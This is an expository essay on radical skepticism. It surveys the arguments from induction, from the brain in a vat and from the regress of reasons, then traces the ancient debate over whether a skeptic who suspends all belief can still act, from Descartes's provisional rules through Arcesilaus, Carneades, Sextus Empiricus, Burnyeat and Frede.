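# Radical Skepticism and the Practical Limits of Doubting Everything

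## What does the radical skeptic claim, and on what grounds?

Radical skepticism is the view that we are not justified in believing whole classes of things we ordinarily think we know, such as that tables and other people exist or that the sun will rise tomorrow. Its history begins in Greece, where *skeptikos* meant an inquirer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010), the Greek skeptics' most controversial ambition was to live without belief. René Descartes turned skeptical arguments into a method of inquiry in the 1630s and 1640s, and David Hume extended them to all reasoning from experience a century later. Philosophers still debate these arguments, but few now recommend skepticism as a way to live. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that they treat it as a paradox, a valid argument from plausible premises to an absurd conclusion,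 which suggests that we have misunderstood something about knowledge or reasons.

An old practical objection to the skeptic is that anyone who crosses a road relies on there being a road. Whether this objection weakens the skeptic's position depends on what exactly the skeptic claims, and several quite different positions are called skepticism.

### Ordinary doubt and philosophical doubt

In everyday speech, a skeptic is someone who rejects what most people accept, such as the moon landings. Doubts of that kind can be answered, at least in principle. Peter Klein, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, gave the example of Anne, who says that the bird in front of her is a robin. A friend doubts it because the breast is too orange and the bird flutters too much. Anne can resolve the doubt with other facts about birds. She can show that the first ground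 is false by opening a field guide full of very orange robins, or she can accept the second and explain that the bird flutters because it has damaged its tail feathers.

Philosophical doubt covers every member of a class at once, so no member can be used to settle doubts about another. Klein used two films to illustrate how this differs from ordinary doubt. The hero of *The Truman Show* has an ordinary problem. He has lived since birth on a television set without knowing it, but he eventually finds convincing evidence of this. In *The Matrix*, by contrast, machines supply people with a complete simulated world, and as long as the simulation runs properly, nothing they could examine would reveal it.

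A skeptic can deny that we have knowledge or that our beliefs are justified. Knowledge requires truth as well as justification, among other things, so a person might lack knowledge of something and still have good reasons to believe it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore treats skepticism about knowledge as the weaker thesis. Juan Comesaña and Klein, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* in January 2026, think that someone convinced by a skeptical argument that they lack knowledge should generally suspend judgment too, which means considering the claim and neither believing nor disbelieving it. For example, if you know that you do not know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, you should suspend judgment about it. This reasoning is less persuasive for a farmer who admits that he does not know it will rain but has good reason to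 believe that it will. A skeptic who wants to show that our beliefs are unjustified therefore does better to attack justification directly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* separates belief-defeating doubt, which shakes a person's conviction, from justification-defeating doubt, which may leave the conviction just as firm but without adequate support. Radical skepticism is a thesis about support, so someone could accept it and still believe as firmly as before that the breakfast table is there. Much of the dispute about whether anyone can live as a skeptic concerns what to make of such a person.

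### How much the skeptic doubts

Comesaña and Klein sort skeptics by how wide a range of claims they doubt. Their Humean skeptic allows that we know what we directly experience and what follows from it by deduction. If you can see that it is sunny, and you know that there is a picnic in the park whenever it is sunny, you may conclude that there is a picnic. But you may not conclude that the sun will come out tomorrow, because your evidence does not entail it. A Cartesian skeptic also denies that you know it is sunny today. You know only how things seem to you, so you know that you seem to have hands but not that you have them. A Pyrrhonian skeptic does not grant even that knowledge, and holds that suspension of judgment is the only justified attitude to any claim, including this one.

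That last position calls for universal doubt, which means doubting every belief at once, including the beliefs used in doubting. The Humean and Cartesian positions are radical but do not call for universal doubt.

Comesaña and Klein are right to use the three names as labels "without any particular claim to historical accuracy". Descartes raised skeptical doubts to defeat them. In Klein's earlier account, the historical Pyrrhonians withheld assent only from what was not evident, which included everything open to genuine dispute. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, finds no established consensus even on what Hume was trying to prove.

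### The argument from induction

Suppose you are standing at the top of a staircase that you have used every day for ten years, and you believe that it will hold you this morning. Hume's argument, in terms of justification, runs like this:

1. You are justified in believing that the stairs will hold only if you are justified in believing that things you have not yet experienced will resemble, in the relevant respects, things that you have. (This is the principle of the uniformity of nature.)
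2. A justification for that principle would have to be either a deductive proof or an argument from experience.
3. No deductive proof can establish it.
4. No argument from experience can establish it without assuming it.
5. So you are not justified in believing that the stairs will hold.

Ten years of safe descents do not entail a safe one today. Something has to link the past to the present case, and the first premise supplies the uniformity of nature. Better evidence does not remove the need for that link. You might know a good deal about carpentry and the strength of oak, but people learned those things by observing other timber on other days. Comesaña and Klein similarly point out that our grounds for expecting the sunrise include the stability of the solar system, which we also know through induction.

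The choice between proof and experience comes from a division Hume makes at the start of his discussion in *An Enquiry concerning the Human Understanding*. He divides everything we can inquire into into relations of ideas, like Pythagoras's theorem, and matters of fact. Proof applies to relations of ideas and establishes only what could not have been otherwise. But nature could have been otherwise. A world whose regularities all end at nine o'clock this morning involves no contradiction, so we cannot prove that ours is not such a world. We are left with experience. Relying on the past has worked very well so far, but that tells us about tomorrow only if tomorrow will be like the past, which is the point in question. Hume called this "evidently going in a circle". Saying only that the stairs will *probably* hold does not avoid the circle, because Hume's objection was explicitly to probable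 arguments.

Some philosophers accept that using induction to justify induction is circular but deny that the circle is vicious. Kant thought that we can know independently of experience that nature is uniform. Karl Popper accepted Hume's conclusion but held that neither science nor ordinary life needs inductive knowledge, though even climbing stairs seems to depend on expecting them to hold as they have before.

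### The argument from a skeptical scenario

Hume's argument does not cast doubt on beliefs about the present, but the usual argument for Cartesian skepticism does. It begins with a skeptical scenario, a situation that would seem just like ordinary life while most ordinary beliefs were false. Descartes used a dream and a demon. Recent writers prefer a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that reproduces the neural activity of normal perception. Comesaña and Klein define a skeptical scenario, relative to a given belief, as a situation in which you would not know the thing you believe, but which you could not distinguish from one in which you did know it. Under this definition, the belief can be true. A demon might give a disembodied mind the experience of seeing its own hands while dangling some unattached hands in front of it, and the belief that there are hands there would be true by luck.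 The skeptic's argument needs only the simpler kind of scenario, in which the belief is false.

You are at breakfast, and you believe that there is a cup in front of you.

1. If you are justified in believing that there is a cup in front of you, then you are justified in believing that you are not a brain in a vat with no cup anywhere near it.
2. You are not justified in believing that you are not such a brain.
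3. So you are not justified in believing that there is a cup in front of you.

The first premise rests on the closure principle, which says that if you are justified in believing one thing, and it plainly entails another, you are justified in believing the other. Not every property carries over from a claim to what it entails. Comesaña and Klein mention surprise as one that doesn't. It may be surprising that Tomás is taller than his father, but it is not surprising that he is taller than someone. Justification does seem to carry over, since it would be odd to say, "I have every reason to think there is a cup here, but no reason to think this place has any cups."

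The principle needs some qualification. Every claim entails every logical truth, including truths too complicated for anyone to understand, and a person's justification for believing in a cup doesn't justify them in believing all of those. So defenders restrict closure to entailments that are obvious to the person, between claims which that person can grasp and which could have been false. They also read "justified in believing" as having justification available, since many people who are justified in believing in a cup have never thought about vats. The skeptic can accept all of these changes, because the cup's existence is obviously incompatible with the vat scenario in which there is no cup.

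The second premise is plausible because your evidence would be the same in both situations. You can pick up the cup, tap it, or ask your neighbor whether she sees it too. The brain in the vat would have the experience of doing each of these things, with the same results, and this holds for anything else you might offer as evidence that you are not in the vat.

The skeptic's argument applies even if justified belief does not require certainty. Fallibilism holds that we can know or justifiably believe things on grounds that do not exclude every possibility of error. It is a good answer to many skeptical arguments, but not to this one, because neither premise mentions certainty. Comesaña and Klein restate closure for degrees of justification: if one claim entails another, the second is justified to at least the degree that the first is. So if the claim about the cup meets even a low standard,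 such as mere plausibility, then so does the claim that you are not a brain in a vat. The skeptic denies that the claim about the vat meets even a low standard.

Credences, which are degrees of confidence from 0 to 1, behave in the same way. If there is a cup in front of you, you cannot be a brain in a cupless place, so a credence of 0.9 in the cup commits you to a credence of at least 0.9 that you are not such a brain. Your experience cannot have given you that confidence, because the vat hypothesis predicts the look and feel of the cup perfectly, and by Bayes's rule, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well does not change the odds between them. So you must have had the confidence before the evidence, and the skeptic asks what entitled you to it. Philosophers have rejected each of the two premises. Some deny closure, and others argue that we have grounds for dismissing the vat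 hypothesis or are entitled to dismiss it without grounds.

### The regress of reasons

Neither of these arguments casts doubt on your beliefs about your own mind, so the skeptic needs the regress argument to reach a conclusion with no exceptions. That argument, which descends from ancient "modes" associated with Agrippa, works by repeatedly asking for reasons and doesn't require a demon.

You believe that the pharmacy closes at six. Asked why, you mention the sign on the door. Asked why you trust the sign, you say that it has been right before. Asked how you know that, you appeal to your memory, and now you must say something for your memory. There seem to be only three ways for this to go. You produce new reasons for ever, you come back to a reason you have already given, or you stop. Comesaña and Klein turn the predicament into an argument, here slightly condensed:

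1. Every justified belief is either basic, meaning that its justification owes nothing to other beliefs, or inferential, meaning that its justification comes at least partly from other beliefs.
2. No justified belief is basic.
3. So every justified belief gets its justification from belonging to a chain of beliefs, linked by relations of support.
4. Every such chain is endless, or contains a circle, or contains a belief that is not justified.
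5. No belief gets its justification from a chain of any of these kinds.
6. So no belief is justified.

The division into basic and inferential beliefs is true by definition, and if there are no basic beliefs, the list of possible chains is complete. The argument therefore depends on the denial of basic beliefs and on the claim that none of the chains can justify a belief. Both are easy to motivate. Someone who stops giving reasons has merely asserted something, and an opponent could assert the contrary with equal right. Someone who argues in a circle has used a claim to support itself. And no one could finish giving an endless series of reasons.

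Every way out of the regress has supporters and drawbacks. Foundationalists hold that there are basic beliefs and that experience justifies them. Experience is not itself belief, since the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are equal. But foundationalists have to explain why an experience, which can mislead, should justify anything, and some of them reply that no further explanation exists. Coherentists replace the chain with a web, in which beliefs support one another by fitting together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the counterexample of a paranoid person, cut off from the world, whose beliefs fit together very well. Infinitists accept the endless series and must explain how a finite mind can hold it. They usually count as beliefs the things a person is merely disposed to accept, such as that 17 is larger than 1, and likewise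 for every whole number after 17. Others allow a chain to end in something that is not justified and does not need to be.

Pyrrhonians would not have endorsed premises 1 to 5, because they suspended judgment about everything. Comesaña and Klein point out that this does not help the rest of us, because the question is whether *we* accept the premises.

### Descartes's method and his provisional rules

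In the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641; Ian Johnston's 2012 translation), Descartes used doubt as a method for establishing something firm and lasting in the sciences. He resolved to withhold assent from whatever was not entirely certain, just as he would from what was plainly false. Any reason for doubt would be enough to reject an opinion. He planned to attack the principles on which his opinions rested, since examining each opinion individually would take forever.

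Descartes builds his doubt in stages. He begins with the senses, which sometimes deceive us, at least about small and distant things. He then extends the doubt to things close by, such as his sitting by the fire in a winter robe with paper in his hands. He has dreamed exactly that while lying undressed in bed, and he can find no certain sign by which to tell waking from sleep. Even a dreamer can count on two and three making five, so Descartes next asks how he knows that an all-powerful God has not made him go wrong every time he adds. Denying that such a God exists doesn't remove the doubt, since the less powerful the cause of his existence, the likelier it is that his faculties are defective. The famous demon, who spends all his energy on deceiving Descartes, comes last and serves a more modest purpose. Descartes imagines him as a counterweight to old opinions, which return by force of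 habit. When Pierre Gassendi objected that treating everything as false looked like a new prejudice, Descartes answered, in the *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, that one straightens a curved stick by bending it the other way.

This doubt is more demanding than the argument about the cup, because a mere possibility, with no evidence in its favor, is enough to disqualify a belief. It is also less destructive. In the First Meditation, Descartes's old opinions remain "very probable", and it is much more reasonable to believe them than to deny them, which the skeptic who argues from closure does not concede. Descartes's doubt is also not strictly universal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of his epistemology, he applied it to every candidate for knowledge but exempted the tools he meant to rebuild with. He kept reasoning while he supposed that the demon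 was deceiving him, and he began rebuilding from the one thing the demon could not make false, that he existed while he was thinking.

Descartes was careful to keep his doubt out of his daily affairs. In the *Meditations*, he says that no amount of distrust would be excessive, because he is concerned for the moment with knowledge and not with action. In the *Principles of Philosophy*, he adds that if we waited to free ourselves from our doubts before acting, we would often lose the chance to act.

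Descartes had decided how to live in the meantime long before he wrote either book, and he published an account of it in *A Discourse on Method* in 1637. A man who pulls down his house needs somewhere to live while he rebuilds, he wrote, so he adopted a provisional morality of "three or four maxims". He would obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion of his childhood, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the sensible people around him. He would judge those opinions more by what people did than by what they said, partly because many people do not know what they believe. Once he had adopted an opinion, even a doubtful one, he would follow it as steadily as if it were certain. He compared this to how travelers lost in a forest should walk as straight as they can in one direction, even one picked by chance, since they will at least end up somewhere better than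 the middle of the forest. He would try to master his desires before he tried to change the world. Finally, after reviewing other occupations, he decided to continue cultivating his reason. He exempted these maxims and the truths of faith from his doubt, and spent the next nine years traveling.

Descartes's provisional rules are sensible, but they rely on judgments of probability that his doubt left intact. He says that when we cannot find out what is true, we should act on what is most probable. That is good advice for someone who can still tell what is probable. A person who accepted Hume's argument could not say that walking straight ahead would probably lead a lost traveler out of a forest, because that judgment relies on past experience of forests. The rules show how to act without certainty, but not how to act without justified belief, which the radical skeptic says we lack.

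### The practical objection in three forms

Descartes told Gassendi that the ancient skeptics who carried doubt into daily life, and whose friends had to keep them from walking off precipices, deserved to be laughed at. This ridicule can mean that nobody could act on universal doubt, that nobody sincerely holds it, or that nobody can coherently state it. Each of these objections needs its own evidence.

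The charge that nobody could act on radical skepticism is called the inactivity objection, or *apraxia* in Greek. According to this objection, a person must take some things to be true in order to act, such as that this is bread or that the door is over there. Someone without beliefs would therefore do nothing, or would flail about and soon die. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the ancient skeptics raises the worry that forming no beliefs would be "a kind of cognitive suicide". The objection applies to people who have really stopped believing, and its force depends on whether action requires belief or only something weaker, such as the way things appear. Someone who grants that their belief in the stairs lacks justification, but keeps the belief, still has a problem, but they can walk down the stairs, so the objection does not directly apply to them.

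Some critics infer from the same behavior that the skeptic is insincere. The professed skeptic looks both ways before crossing the road. This is a practical contradiction, a clash between a doubt someone professes and what that person regularly does, and the critic concludes that the doubt is not real. Gassendi told Descartes that no one would believe he had really convinced himself that everything he formerly knew was false. Descartes largely agreed, and wrote in the synopsis of the *Meditations* that no one of sound mind had ever seriously doubted that there is a world or that human beings have bodies. This was consistent with his argument, since his doubt was about justification. If the charge of insincerity is correct, we learn what the skeptic believes, but the premises about the cup and the vat are as plausible as before. The arguments do not even require that anyone be a skeptic. The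 Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that if the premises express standards to which we all hold ourselves, the problem lies in our own practice of giving reasons.

Of the three complaints, only the one about coherence concerns the content of the skeptic's position. Anyone who argues that no belief is justified seems to be offering that very belief as justified. Comesaña and Klein find no formal contradiction here, because suspension of judgment could be the only justified attitude to every claim, including the claim that it is the only justified attitude. To derive an inconsistency, the critic needs the further principle that anyone committed to a claim is also committed to belief in that claim being justified. Most people would accept this principle without much thought, but the Pyrrhonian will suspend judgment about it along with everything else. Comesaña and Klein therefore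 doubt that self-refutation adds an independent objection. The position is more awkward for someone who was persuaded of universal skepticism by the regress argument. That person believed the argument's premises, concluded from them that no belief is justified, and must now decide what to do about having believed the premises.

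## Can someone act without believing anything?

The inactivity objection predates the skeptics who had to answer it. In the fourth book of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues against people who hold that the same thing can both be so and not be so. He asks why such a person walks to Megara when he thinks he should, instead of staying at home, and why he never walks into a well or over a precipice in his path. He plainly takes care not to fall, so he cannot think that falling and not falling are equally good. A person who really judged nothing would be no different from a plant. Aristotle concludes that everyone makes unqualified judgments, at least about what is better and worse.

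Aristotle's opponents asserted contradictions, whereas a skeptic suspends judgment. Aristotle also reasons from what people do to what they must believe, while the later objection reasons from a lack of belief to a lack of action. But both arguments assume that someone who walks around a well judges that the well is there and that falling in would be bad. To answer either argument, a skeptic has to explain how a person could walk around the well without making those judgments.

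### The stories about Pyrrho

According to one ancient tradition, Pyrrho of Elis, after whom the Pyrrhonians were named, took no precautions. He faced carts, precipices and dogs as they came, leaving nothing to the judgment of his senses, while his friends followed close behind and kept him out of harm's way. Descartes mentioned these friends to Gassendi. Diogenes Laertius repeats the story in his *Vitae philosophorum*, citing the biographer Antigonus of Carystus, but immediately adds a denial. Aenesidemus, who revived Pyrrhonian skepticism in the first century BCE, held that Pyrrho, who lived to be nearly ninety, suspended judgment only in his philosophy and did not lack foresight in everyday life.

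Pyrrho's long life fits Aenesidemus's claim that he behaved sensibly better than the story that his friends kept him out of danger. But attentive friends could also explain it, and Aenesidemus had an obvious interest in presenting the founder as sane. The other anecdotes conflict. In one, Pyrrho walks past a drowning man without concern, and in another a dog frightens him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also seems to have recommended following appearances, which should have led him to avoid oncoming carts. He was arguably not a skeptic in the later sense, since he probably taught that things themselves are indeterminate. So the stories are poor evidence of what happens to someone who suspends judgment.

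Even if the story of a skeptic walking in front of carts were true, it would not show that suspending belief makes action impossible, because walking is an action. *Scepticisme, apraxia et rationalité* (Machuca, 2019) sorts the ancient objections into four. Critics charged that the skeptic would do nothing at all, would not act morally, would not act as a rational being, or would not act prudently. The story supports only the last charge, and an answer to one charge may not answer the others.

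### The Stoic theory of action

The strongest charge, that the skeptic would do nothing at all, rests on premises from the Stoics, whose school Zeno founded in Athens around 300 BCE. Suppose you are thirsty and see a jug of water. In their account, you cannot help having the impression that you should drink the water, but it is up to you whether to assent to that impression, reject it or suspend judgment. If you assent, you form the belief that you should drink. Assent to this kind of impression is also an impulse to act, so you drink unless something outside you prevents it.

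The Stoics put assent between the impression and the action because they wanted our actions to be up to us. We do not choose our impressions, so if these set off our actions by themselves, it would be hard to see how we could be responsible for what we do. The inactivity objection follows directly from this theory:

1. Nobody acts without an impulse to act.
2. A human being has such an impulse only by assenting to the impression that something is to be done.
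3. To assent to an impression is to believe that things are as they appear in it.
4. Someone who suspends judgment about everything assents to nothing.
5. So someone who suspends judgment about everything never acts.

The skeptics' case for suspending judgment about everything also began from a Stoic premise. The Stoics held that we should assent only to "cognitive" impressions, which by themselves make clear that they show things exactly as they are. Arcesilaus, who took over Plato's Academy in about 268 BCE (Thorsrud, *Arcesilaus and Carneades*), replied that any such impression could have a misleading counterpart indistinguishable from it, as one egg can look just like another. If no impression passes the Stoics' test, then by their own rule nobody should assent to anything. The inactivity objection was meant to show that this result was intolerable.

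In Cicero's *Academica*, a character named Lucullus objects that we can act only if something appears to us and we assent to it, so rejecting all assent would make action impossible. Elsewhere, he says the agent must also grasp that the impression is true. Machuca points out that the official Stoic position was weaker, since the Stoics allowed that people also act on impressions they have accepted without grasping them. The weaker version is a greater threat to the skeptic because people who act without knowledge are easy to find, while someone who acts without any belief at all is much harder to find.

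Plutarch, who sympathized with the Academy, was unimpressed by the objection that someone without beliefs could not act. In *Adversus Coloten*, he compares the opponents who took this objection from the Stoics to people holding up a Gorgon's head, and reports that they eventually tired of it and gave up.

### Arcesilaus on acting without assent

Arcesilaus wrote nothing, but later authors preserve two answers that scholars usually credit to him. The first rejects premise 2. Plutarch reports that suspension of judgment leaves both the impression and the impulse in place. When something appears suitable to us, we are already moving toward it, without needing to form an opinion first. The skeptic avoids only assent, which is where error arises. In the case of the jug, the water looks good to drink, and you reach for it.

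Colotes, a follower of Epicurus, asked why someone who suspends judgment goes to the bath and not to the mountain, or why he walks to the door and not into the wall when he wants to go to the marketplace. Plutarch answers in *Adversus Coloten* that the bath appears to him as a bath and the door as a door. He adds that an Epicurean is badly placed to ask, because the Epicureans held that the senses never err and that falsehood enters only when we add a belief to what we perceive. The skeptic perceives the door, which is enough to get him through it, without adding a belief that could be false.

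This is a good answer to the charge of total inactivity, but the Stoics thought it described the behavior of an animal, since a dog also goes through the door and not into the wall. Critics complained that Arcesilaus was robbing people of their minds. Another problem is that people usually have several impressions at once. The bath looks inviting, but so does the marketplace, and you have promised to visit a friend. If each impression produced an impulse and the skeptic had no way to choose between them, the skeptic would be unable to act.

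The second answer explains how a skeptic can choose. According to Sextus Empiricus, Arcesilaus held that a person who suspends judgment about everything will regulate his choices by "the reasonable", and that a right action is one that has a reasonable defense once it is done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to complete the first answer. On its reading, Arcesilaus's agents think about their options and choose what looks more plausible without affirming that it is true, so they would be acting as rational beings. But someone who visits the friend because it is the reasonable thing to do seems to believe that it is reasonable. Arcesilaus would have to say that it only appears reasonable, and that this appearance is enough to act on.

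We don't know whether Arcesilaus held this view himself. Machuca thinks he took the notion of the reasonable from the Stoics to show them that their own theory already contained a guide to action that did not depend on cognitive impressions. If so, the argument works against the Stoics but doesn't show how a skeptic lives. Casey Perin presents the problem as a dilemma, reported in the essay *Arcesilaus*. If Arcesilaus had philosophical views, they must be consistent with his refusal to hold any. If he had none, it is hard to explain why he argued against other people's views.

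### Carneades and the rope that might be a snake

Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BCE, pointed out that people in states of madness act on their delusions as easily as other people act on what they see. So the special clarity that the Stoics attributed to cognitive impressions cannot be what makes an impression move us to act. Carneades proposed that we act on impressions we find persuasive, and test them more thoroughly when more depends on them.

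You go into a dark room to fetch a rope and see something coiled on the floor. It looks like a rope, so the impression is persuasive, and in a minor matter that may be enough. When more is at stake, the impression should also be "undiverted", meaning that none of the impressions around it conflicts with it. In the most serious matters, those that bear on your happiness, the impression should guide you only if it remains persuasive after you closely examine it and its surroundings. Because the coiled thing could be a snake, you look more carefully and poke it with a stick before you pick it up.

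Carneades' account of acting on persuasive impressions describes sensible conduct much better than the stories about Pyrrho do, and it answers the charge of imprudence. It also allows a kind of rational action without certainty. Some scholars read Carneades as an early theorist of likelihood because Cicero translated his word for "persuasive" as *probabile*. Unlike someone who acts on credences, however, Carneades did not assign numbers to persuasiveness.

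Carneades distinguished "approval" from assent as the Stoics understood it, which commits a person to things actually being so. His followers disagreed about whether approval involves belief. Clitomachus took him to exclude belief, while Philo and Metrodorus thought that he allowed beliefs of some kind. The rope example favors Philo and Metrodorus. If you poke a coil with a stick because a snake would move, and then pick it up because it didn't, most people would say that you have come to believe, tentatively, that it is a rope. Carneades could reply that you have affirmed nothing and remain ready to find that you were wrong. But a fallibilist who believes that it is a rope is ready for that too, so approval differs from belief only in the refusal to affirm. If that difference isn't enough, Carneades has explained how to act without certainty but not without belief, and premise 3 still stands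 for any assent that we would ordinarily call belief.

### Sextus Empiricus on following appearances

Sextus Empiricus, a physician who wrote around 200 CE, is the main source for Pyrrhonian skepticism. In his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he distinguishes two senses of "criterion". One is a standard for deciding what is real or true, and the other is a guide for action. The skeptic has no standard of the first kind and acts on appearances, which come to us whether we want them or not. For example, nobody disputes that honey appears sweet, but people disagree about whether it really is, and the skeptic suspends judgment on that question.

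Sextus explains that "we are not able to be utterly inactive", and divides the everyday practice that skeptics follow into four parts. Nature makes us able to perceive and think. Feelings compel us, as when hunger leads us to food and thirst to drink. Laws and customs teach us, for the purposes of daily life, to accept piety as good and impiety as bad. Training lets us practice skills. So a Pyrrhonian physician might eat because he is hungry, attend a religious festival because people in his city do, and bandage a patient's arm as his teachers showed him. He can do all this without deciding whether hunger is bad by nature or whether there are gods. Sextus thought that suspending judgment also made the physician calmer, because he feels hunger and pain like anyone else but does not add the belief that they are bad.

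Sextus says the skeptic assents to what is forced on him. When he is cold, for example, he would not say, "I think I am not cold." The Stoics would have objected that forced assent is a contradiction in terms, since they defined assent as up to us. Sextus seems to mean something weaker, an acknowledgment of how one is affected, and he denies that this is belief. Here he rejects the Stoic argument. If such acknowledgment can lead to action, premise 3 is false of it, and if it is not assent at all, premise 2 is false.

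Acting without belief is harder to explain when appearances conflict. Diogenes Laertius records an ancient dilemma about a tower that looks round from one place and square from another. If the skeptic prefers neither appearance, he will be inactive, and if he follows one, he no longer treats them as equally strong. The same problem arises within the four parts of everyday practice that Sextus lists. Grgić (2016), in *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*, imagines a skeptic who is hungry and drawn to a sandwich, but is also used to obeying a law that forbids her to eat that day. Both appearances belong to everyday practice, and Sextus's list doesn't rank one above the other.

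Machuca replies that a skeptic choosing between two courses of action, such as eating or not eating, will find one more persuasive psychologically. Her upbringing, temperament and hunger make it so, and she does not claim that the course is better supported. This explains how she can act, but it also shows how far Sextus moved from Carneades, who, on the usual reading, tested his impressions to find out which deserved to be followed.

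### The vegetable and the tyrant

Sextus replies to the inactivity objection most fully in *Against the Ethicists* (sections 162 to 166), where he answers two charges together. The first is that all of life consists of choosing and avoiding, so a person who does neither has given up on life and "stays fixed like some vegetable". The second is that the skeptic is inconsistent. If a tyrant orders him to do something unspeakable (in Diogenes Laertius's version, to butcher his own father), he will either refuse and choose death or obey to escape torture. Either way, he prefers one thing to another, which the critics take to show that he is confident that some things really are to be chosen and others avoided.

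The tyrant's order is a harder case than the jug or the door. A thirsty man could drink without thinking about it, but here no bodily feeling settles what the skeptic does, because fear pulls him one way and love for his father the other. He cannot wait either, because doing nothing would be disobeying. Grgić adds that the example exposes a gap in the appeal to appearances. If a room appears hot to a skeptic, she cannot help acknowledging that it does, but the appearance does not force her to move to a cooler spot.

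Sextus concedes that the skeptic does not live by philosophical reasoning, "for as far as this is concerned he is inactive". If the skeptic could act only on a proven theory of good and evil, he would indeed be a vegetable. But he can choose some things and avoid others by following non-philosophical practice. When he faces the tyrant, he will "perhaps" choose one course and avoid the other by following the preconception that fits his ancestral laws and customs. He will even bear the situation more easily than his critics would, because he suffers what is happening to him without also believing that it is bad by nature.

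This reply answers the charge of inconsistency as the critics stated it. They assumed that a preference must rest on a conviction about what is really good, but Sextus describes one that rests on upbringing. People usually recoil from incest without consulting a theory first. But Sextus never says which course the skeptic will take, which understandably worried people. A skeptic whose customs forbid him to kill his father will probably refuse a tyrant's order to do so, but by the same reasoning he would probably obey if he had been taught that a tyrant's orders come first. Aristocles, an ancient critic whom Machuca quotes, asked what kind of citizen, judge or friend such a person would be. Machuca answers that a skeptic still feels aversion to murder, and that temperament and experience can lead him to act against the norms of his community. These influences would make the skeptic less servile,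 but they would not make his conduct more reliable.

It also seems odd to call this life non-philosophical. Grgić points out that ordinary people obey their laws largely because they believe the laws are right. Someone who obeys the same laws while suspending judgment about whether anything is right or wrong behaves as her neighbors do, but for reasons they would hardly recognize.

Katja Vogt, whose interpretation Machuca discusses, concludes that Sextus's skeptic is active without acting in the full sense. He does the things an ordinary life involves, but Sextus does not try to show that he is a rational agent who is responsible for them. Machuca thinks the skeptic is more rational than this suggests, and other people less so. The skeptic's natural ability to think includes weighing arguments and planning, even if he never affirms that reason leads to truth. Machuca also cites psychological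 studies which suggest that many of our moral judgments and votes come from emotion, and that we find reasons for them afterwards. Richard Bett objected that emotions may involve beliefs. If they do, the studies show that we are less reflective than we suppose, but not whether anyone acts without belief.

### Does someone who follows appearances have beliefs?

Whether someone can act without believing anything depends on what counts as a belief. Grgić distinguishes a standard sense, in which believing something means taking it to be true, from a looser sense, in which it means only being disposed to act in a certain way. In the looser sense, the objection that action requires belief is correct but harmless. Anyone who regularly goes around wells has a belief about them, but the skeptic never promised to give up his dispositions. In the standard sense, the objection needs the Stoic claim that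 we can act only if we take an impression to be true. Machuca thinks animals refute this claim, because dogs avoid carts and precipices and, on the theory of animal behavior he accepts, do so without recognizing anything as true. If he is right about dogs, action without belief in the standard sense is possible, at least for actions as simple as drinking or getting out of the way. That does not establish that a human being could live a whole life this way, with its promises, medical training and philosophical arguments.

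Myles Burnyeat argued in 1980 that nobody can act without believing anything. In *Can the Skeptic Live His Skepticism?*, he tried to support with argument what critics such as Hume had mostly just asserted, that everyday life dispels the Pyrrhonian's doubts. According to Hauptli (2005), who disputes the argument, Burnyeat accepted that the skeptic could eat and cross the street. In perception, how things appear can differ from what we believe about them, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. Burnyeat's objection was to the skeptic's own philosophy. The skeptic suspends judgment because he finds the arguments on both sides of a question equally strong, but Burnyeat saw hardly any difference between accepting a conclusion on the basis of an argument and believing it.

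Burnyeat's second argument concerns the skeptic's peace of mind. A person torn between two equally strong cases might be anxious. If he is calm, he must be satisfied that the two sides are balanced and that no answer is coming, and this looks like a belief. The skeptic can avoid it only by treating his own thoughts as he treats sensations, as things that happen to him and to which he is not committed. Burnyeat called this a "detachment from himself" and did not think a person could achieve it. It seems to leave no one to weigh the arguments and live by the result.

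The argument is less decisive than it looks, because an argument can appear sound to someone who does not believe its conclusion. Many people have failed to find the mistake in one of Zeno's proofs that nothing moves, yet still believe in motion. Burnyeat could answer that they resist the conclusion because they firmly believe the opposite, while the skeptic has no such belief. Hauptli proposes instead that we take literally Sextus's claim to record how things appear to him at the moment, like a chronicler. On this reading, the skeptic recounts the arguments, and he and his listeners find themselves suspending judgment, just as people absorb a fable's moral without deducing it. Hauptli admits that Sextus sometimes writes as if he were drawing a conclusion. The proposal also makes it hard to see how the skeptic could be inquiring into anything, as Sextus insisted he was.

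Burnyeat's reading also creates a problem for the critic who argues that skeptics could not act. If it is correct, no human being can suspend judgment about everything, but the reason is not that they would fall into wells or walk in front of carts. Someone who believed only that opposing arguments were evenly balanced, and otherwise followed appearances, could still act, so the inactivity objection would not apply to them.

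Michael Frede argued in *The Sceptic's Beliefs* (1979) that a Pyrrhonian skeptic can hold everyday beliefs. A skeptic who has just come in from the street and is asked whether it is still raining would answer yes or no without hesitation, and would mean what anyone else means. He would not, however, claim to have seen into the true nature of things. Frede relied on a passage in which Sextus denies that the skeptic holds dogmas in the sense of "assent to some non-evident object of investigation in the sciences". He took this to leave everyday beliefs alone. In Frede's terms, the skeptic can have a view without taking a position on how things are in actual fact.

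On this reading, the inactivity objection fails because the skeptic has all the beliefs he needs to find his umbrella, but he becomes much less radical. Jonathan Barnes called a skeptic who keeps his everyday beliefs "urbane" and one who suspends judgment about everything "rustic". He doubted that Sextus's words could limit the doubt to science. Almost anything can become non-evident once someone asks about it, including whether honey is sweet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the Greek word for how the skeptic lives, *adoxastōs*, means "without belief", not just "undogmatically". It is also unclear what is left of the view that it is raining once we remove the thought that this is true. If nothing is left, the skeptic has no belief, and the original objection returns. If he keeps the thought, he believes that it is raining as everyone else does, and he is skeptical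 only about theories.

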